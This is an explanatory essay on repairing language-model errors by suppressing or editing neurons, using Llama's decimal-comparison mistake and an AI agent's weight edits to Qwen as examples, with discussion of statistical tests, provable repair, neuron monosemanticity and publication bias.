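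Llama has 458,752 neurons, so testing each one at a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 22,900 even if none were related to decimals. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about one in nine million. Testing many themes also produces false positives. If a researcher tries 20 useless themes, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

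Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve every problem. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because several popular methods give plausible explanations even for those networks. It also warns of overdetermination, where any one of several mechanisms in a trained network is enough to produce the same behaviour. Different researchers can then attribute one error to different causes, each supported by experiments that seem to work.

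### A fair test of the Bible-verse repair

Before the test, the researchers would finalize the list of 500 neurons, the replacement value and the tokens at which to apply it. They would then ask the same questions with and without suppression, using decimal endings they had not used to choose the neurons.

| Questions | Example | Result a good repair should give |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number is larger | 9.8 or 9.11 | More correct answers |
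| Longer number is larger | 9.3 or 9.47 | No loss |
| Same length | 9.30 or 9.47 | No loss |
| Which is smaller? | 9.8 or 9.11 | More correct answers |
| Order of verses | Does 9:11 come after 9:8? | No loss |
| Knowledge of the Bible | Complete or identify a verse | No loss |
| Software versions | Is 9.11 newer than 9.8? | No loss |
| General ability | Written answers, long reasoning, perplexity, standard benchmarks | No loss |

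Meng and colleagues' published test covers only the first row. The first three rows should count equally in any overall score, so that a preference for shorter or longer numbers can't raise that score. Each question should also be asked in several wordings and in both orders.

The researchers could make 99 control groups of 500 neurons, matched by layer and activity. If the Bible-verse group produced a larger improvement than all of them, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 100. To account for the search itself, they could shuffle the descriptions among matched neurons, repeat the whole search, and measure the improvement it finds.

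Researchers should count corrected answers and newly wrong ones separately. Suppose suppression makes 25 correct answers wrong and corrects 15 others on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The net loss is 10 answers, or one percentage point, but when 40 answers change, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √40 ≈ 6. That loss would be weak evidence of damage, and no measured loss would be weak evidence of safety.

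### Repairs with a mathematical guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that repairs a network by changing one chosen layer. The user lists inputs and states what the output must satisfy for each one. The algorithm then finds the smallest change to that layer that meets every requirement, or proves that no change to it can.

For decimals, the requirement might be that the wrong answer trails by at least 0.1 logits on every listed question. If m is its present lead on one question, g is the gradient of that lead with respect to the layer's weights, and Δ is the change to those weights, then the condition is

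m + g · Δ ≤ −0.1

Suppose that m is 1.2, the layer has only two weights, and g is (0.5, 2). Lowering the second weight by 0.65 changes the lead by −1.3, which is just enough. The first weight would have to drop by 2.6 to have the same effect. With many questions there are many such conditions, and finding the smallest Δ that satisfies all of them is a linear program, a standard problem that computers can solve exactly.

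In an ordinary network, the formula would be only an estimate, because changing the weights also changes how later activation functions respond. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by giving the repaired network two channels. The first uses the original weights to set the slope of each activation function, and the second uses those slopes with the edited weights. The output then changes in exact proportion to Δ, but the repaired network is more complicated to run than the original.

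The guarantee covers every listed input and no others. There are 100 × 9 × 90 = 81,000 pairs of decimals that share a whole-number part from 0 to 99, where one has a single nonzero digit after the point and the other has two digits from 10 to 99. Asking about each pair in both orders gives 162,000 questions. A user could list them all for one wording, but the guarantee would not cover the same question with a single word added.

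The theorem applies to networks of any size, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving the linear program can still be slow, because every weight being changed is an unknown. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix that holds the output vectors of one MLP layer would contribute about 59 million unknowns.

The smallest change to the weights does not necessarily do the least damage, since a slight change to an important weight can affect many answers. The user can protect questions about verses and versions by adding them to the list, but questions left off the list are not protected.

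## How common can such repairs be?

Suppressing neurons can properly repair an error only when three conditions hold:

1. The model already computes the right answer to the question it gets wrong, or comes close to it.
2. Something else outweighs that answer, and researchers can separate it from the rest of the computation.
3. The model doesn't need the units responsible for its other work.

Llama's decimal error seems to meet the first condition, because the model answers some wordings of the question correctly. It may meet the second, since suppressing the Bible-verse neurons changed so many answers. Whether it meets the third is unknown, because Meng and colleagues reported no tests of other abilities.

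The share of errors that suppression can repair is then a product of three numbers:

share = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

Suppose the first condition held for half of a model's errors, the second for 40% of those, and the third for half of the errors that met both. Suppression could then repair 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the errors. These figures are invented, and the evidence on the real ones is limited and indirect.

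The answer also depends on whether one counts kinds of mistake or wrong answers. If a model made a thousand kinds of mistake and one kind accounted for half of its wrong answers, repairing that kind would fix 0.1% of the kinds but 50% of the wrong answers.

### When the ability is already there

A recent experiment on two small models gives fairly direct evidence on the first condition. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without training. Qwen often repeated the same reasoning until it reached its token limit. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, the share of answers hitting the limit fell to 33% and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

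Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went in circles. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the loop direction u. A neuron with output vector v pushes the model towards looping by the amount u · v whenever it has a positive activation. Astra changed the output vector to

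v′ = v − α(u · v)u

With α = 1 the neuron no longer pushes along u, and with α = 6 it pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. Astra tried different versions of this edit on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| Every neuron, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every neuron, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

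In the row with α = 1, the edit is closest to suppression and gives about half of the final gain. The rest came from pushing in the opposite direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the whole edit is a special case of steering in which the strength of the push depends on the current activations.

Qwen could already do much of this mathematics. In its default mode, it answers without long reasoning. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% in that mode with the same token limit. The edit removed an obstacle that a user could also have avoided by changing a setting.

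By contrast, Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model, rarely loops, and Astra's edits raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could uncover an existing ability but not add a new one. Two models are far too few to estimate a rate, but the pattern is what the first condition predicts.

One cause can also account for many of a model's errors. In Qwen, a single edit to 128 neurons cut the error rate on MATH-500 from 92.1% to 51.9%, removing about 44% of its wrong answers. Barry got nearly the same result with 16 neurons. He used a linear program, the same kind of calculation as in Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repairs, to find the smallest change that pushed looping text away from u while barely moving productive text. On his own run of MATH-500, the 16-neuron edit scored 51.7% and Astra's scored 50.9%.

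Finding the edit took far more work than making it. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that Astra's best attempt took 158 conversation turns, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage. Astra also had a hint, since its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem.

That attempt had a budget of 50 test runs of the model. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 with a budget of 25. On a test of following instructions, it scored lower with 25 runs (39.9%) than with 10 (49.0%). There was only one attempt per budget, so luck may explain much of this. Anyone who had stopped at 25 runs would have thought that most of Qwen's errors couldn't be repaired. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an error can't be repaired, and any estimate of the repairable share has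 to be reported with the amount of searching behind it.

Other errors fail the first condition more plainly. Li and colleagues sorted mistakes on two-step questions and found that in most of them a step was missing or came too late, and suppression can't supply a step. Even the shortcuts, such as the one about Dupin, are doubtful candidates for repair, because the model may not have been computing the right answer alongside the wrong one.

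An easy way to screen for the first condition is to ask the model the same question in many wordings. If some wordings reliably produce the right answer, more often than chance would explain, the model probably has the ability. If none does, the ability may still exist in a form that no wording elicits, but suppression becomes an unlikely explanation for the error.

### How few neurons can carry a behaviour

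The second condition has better support. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.04% of the model's neurons, are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

They tested a candidate circuit in two ways. Let m be the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". They measured m in the full model, with every neuron replaced by its average (m₀), with only the circuit left working, and with only the circuit replaced by averages. Then

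faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

In an invented example, the full model has a lead of 4.0 logits and m₀ is zero. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues came close to both scores with about 200 neurons.

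Completeness matters more for repair because it measures the effect of suppressing neurons. A score near zero means suppressing 200 neurons removes almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. If 200 neurons can account for a correct preference, a similar number might account for a mistaken one.

Earlier attempts with neurons, such as Marks and colleagues', looked much less promising. Arora and colleagues made the circuits about 100 times smaller just by counting the MLPs' hidden units as neurons instead of their output coordinates. RelP closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

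Subject–verb agreement is an easy case, however. The sentences follow four templates, and each has one right and one wrong verb form. The other neurons keep their average values, so they still supply everything the sentences have in common, including the information that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons only determine whether "is" or "are" follows.

Arora and colleagues steered groups of neurons on the question about Dallas, a task closer to reasoning than choosing verb endings. But both experiments started with behaviour that the model gets right. Training favours developing a tidy mechanism for correct grammar, and it doesn't similarly favour developing one for a mistake.

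The third condition looks doubtful even for this well-behaved circuit. A neuron that signals a plural subject is presumably useful in a large share of English sentences, and the circuit's completeness on one grammar test doesn't show what else a repair would damage.

### Do most neurons have one job?

The third condition would be easier to check if most neurons did a single job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), Cammarata argues that they do. He divides each neuron into two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

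This differs sharply from earlier estimates. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

He has another explanation for many neurons that seem to do unrelated things, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to cases similar to those it already detects, then to cases similar to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

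Tigges and colleagues made the measurements behind the essay, mostly on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

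Other researchers describe neurons very differently. *NeuronScope* calls polysemanticity widespread, and Haider and colleagues call it pervasive. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

Part of this dispute is about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five different criteria that researchers use for a neuron with a single meaning:

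- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects one concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role.
- Nobody can split it into smaller parts.

A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. Cammarata warns that his 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. When he counted only strong activations in the samples he has examined most closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

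The criterion that matters for repairs is a neuron's causal role, and the question to ask about that role depends on how widely the neuron is suppressed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This is encouraging for repairs that suppress a neuron only on decimal questions. It is less helpful for repairs that switch the neuron off everywhere, since a neuron can still affect unrelated texts at different times, as the "John" neuron does.

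Limiting the suppression to the right prompts requires a way to recognise them, and neurons might provide one. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This method generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Recognising a question about decimals should be easier than recognising harmful text. But software versions look exactly like decimals, and a detector that confused the two could worsen the model's answers about versions.

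Even if Cammarata is right about almost every neuron, the third condition wouldn't follow. A "bible" neuron whose function had spread from chapter and verse to other pairs of numbers would count among his 90%, since it would have one main function and a related secondary one. The secondary function would cause the decimal error, but suppressing the neuron would remove the main function too. The damage is easier to predict when neurons have clear functions, which is valuable, but removing a useful function still harms the model.

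The evidence for clean neurons is also strongest when their activations are extreme. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions fit best there. If the suspect neurons in Llama were only moderately active on 9.11, they would be in the range where both the label and the claim that each has a single job are least reliable. Measuring the activations of Meng and colleagues' 500 neurons on the decimal questions would show whether they were, and existing methods can do this.

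Turner and colleagues' work suggests another way in which a mistake could arise without a faulty neuron. A model has to pass many signals through a residual stream with few dimensions, so some unrelated components end up connected. Turner and colleagues call these connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Many of them may never matter because the two components are never active together in ordinary text, but an unusual question could activate both. If some isolated errors arise this way, both components may be useful elsewhere, so cutting the connection between them would be a better repair than suppressing either one.

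### Larger models use more neurons

The neuron responsible for an error would be easier to isolate if few neurons were active at any one time. Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of its model's neuron activations at each token raised prediction error by 2.9%, but the small share that remains can still be many neurons. inneratom-ai found that as models grow, the share of neurons they need falls but the number rises.

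| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 92.2% figure also excludes some of the model's active neurons. Goodfire tested a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLPs consist of many separate blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all of another expert that handles every token. With that expert included, about 18% of the active neurons remained. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, however, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in error.

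One model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token even though 200 control a verb, because the two experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured one choice between two words, with all the other neurons held at their averages. The larger figures are the number of neurons needed to keep every prediction nearly intact when the others are set to zero. A repair requires only the first number to be small, so inneratom-ai's result doesn't show that errors in larger models are spread over more neurons. It does mean that more neurons contribute at each token, which leaves more candidates to search through and more unrelated neurons that a repair could change by accident.

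A direct test would be to take one error that small and large models of the same family share, and find the smallest set of neurons in each model whose suppression corrects it. If the set grew in proportion to the number of active neurons, such repairs would get steadily harder as models get larger.

The leading companies' models may differ in other ways. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on unpublished architectures. The author still expects at least some of the work to transfer.

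### Facts and sums

Factual knowledge seems to be a poor target for small repairs, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it.

That experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, and a repair has to do the opposite. The two may not be equally hard, because the difficulty depends on how far the model's preferred answer leads its nearest rival. Suppose the right answer to a well-known question leads by 6 logits and each relevant neuron contributes 0.05 to that lead. Reversing the answer would take about 120 neurons, while reversing a mistake that leads by only 0.3 logits would take about six. Mistakes with small leads are thus the easiest to repair, but almost any disturbance can also correct them by accident.

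Arithmetic is a harder case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. Individual neurons carry out simple rules of thumb. Each rule detects a pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and favours the answers that fit it. No rule gives the answer alone, but together they explained most of the models' accuracy.

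In an invented example of how such a system fails, a model is asked for 47 + 36. One neuron adds 2.0 to the score of every answer in the eighties, another adds 2.5 to every answer in the nineties, and a third adds 3.0 to every answer that ends in 3. The right answer, 83, scores 5.0, but 93 scores 5.5, so the model answers 93.

Suppressing the neuron for the nineties would correct this sum. But the same neuron makes the model rank 95 above 85 when the question is 58 + 37, so switching it off would cause errors in other sums. This case therefore meets the first two conditions but not the third. The neuron is a normal part of how the model adds, and it happened to be slightly too strong in one case. The Bible-verse neurons, by contrast, were supposed to be interference from another subject.

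Training could fix this by making the neuron respond a little less to that pair of numbers, but suppression cannot make such a fine adjustment. If much of a model's arithmetic works this way, most of its wrong sums probably have no removable cause, and the decimal error would be an exception.

Arithmetic isn't spread evenly through a model, though. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, traced the ability to a limited number of attention heads, with different heads for different operations. Choosing the wrong operation, such as adding when the question calls for subtraction, might therefore involve fewer faulty components than getting one digit wrong.

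### The failures nobody publishes

The successful repairs are weak evidence of how common such repairs can be, because none of these projects began with a random sample of a model's mistakes. Meng and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Hufe and colleagues each began with a kind of error that was already known. The decimal error was famous, and it happened to be associated with several readable themes.

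Failed repairs are also less likely to be published. Suppose research teams try to repair 200 errors, of which 20 are repairable, and succeed with all 20. For nine of the other 180 (5%), they find by chance a repair that appears to work but would fail on held-out questions. The teams publish every apparent success and one in ten failures.

| Outcome | Attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Real repair | 20 | 20 |
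| Lucky repair | 9 | 9 |
| No repair | 171 | 17 |

A reader of the published work would count 29 successes in 46 attempts, or 63%, when the true rate is 10%. Nearly a third of the published successes would be spurious as well. In general, if r is the share of attempts that seem to succeed and f is the share of failures that teams publish, the apparent success rate is

r / (r + (1 − r)f)

With r at 14.5% and f at 10%, this gives the 63%. If teams published no failures, the figure would be 100% whatever the value of r.

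Some researchers do report failures. Takehi and colleagues reported the failure on Gemma, and Nie and colleagues reported a selection of 100 neurons that had no effect. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring a success rate on a whole set, since they made a separate edit for each of many two-step questions. But they edited weights instead of suppressing neurons, all the questions were of one kind, and each edit used the answer to an easier question.

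A useful study would draw perhaps 100 errors at random from those that a model makes on a broad set of questions. The researchers would set the same search budget for every error in advance, and count a repair only if it worked on held-out questions and passed checks for damage. If eight of the 100 passed, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate would run from about 4% to 15%. That range is wide, but far more informative than another successful example. The researchers should also report how many of the model's wrong answers each repair corrected, since one case like Qwen's loops could account for more of them than the other seven combined.

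### Debugging as a product

Companies have begun to sell tools for this kind of work, such as Silico, which Goodfire released in April 2026. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises a way to "understand and debug" a model, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. An agent could greatly reduce the effort needed for the random-sample study, because most of the effort in a repair goes into the search.

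MIT Technology Review covered the launch in *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, which also used the 9.11 question as an example, but the proposed remedy differed from Meng and colleagues'. Developers would find the "Bible" neurons that interfere with the comparison and retrain the model to stop using them for arithmetic.

Retraining gets around the third condition because it can leave the neurons free to handle verses. It can also teach the model something it didn't know, so the first condition no longer applies. Developers then use the neurons to diagnose the error. The drawback is that they need training examples and have to check the whole model again afterwards.

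Goodfire has also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. In September 2026 Ai2, the research institute that makes the open Olmo models, described how Goodfire had used the institute's published data and code to study preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from this training. An outside team can do this only when the developer publishes its training data. Suppression needs only the finished weights, so it remains an option for the many models whose data is secret.
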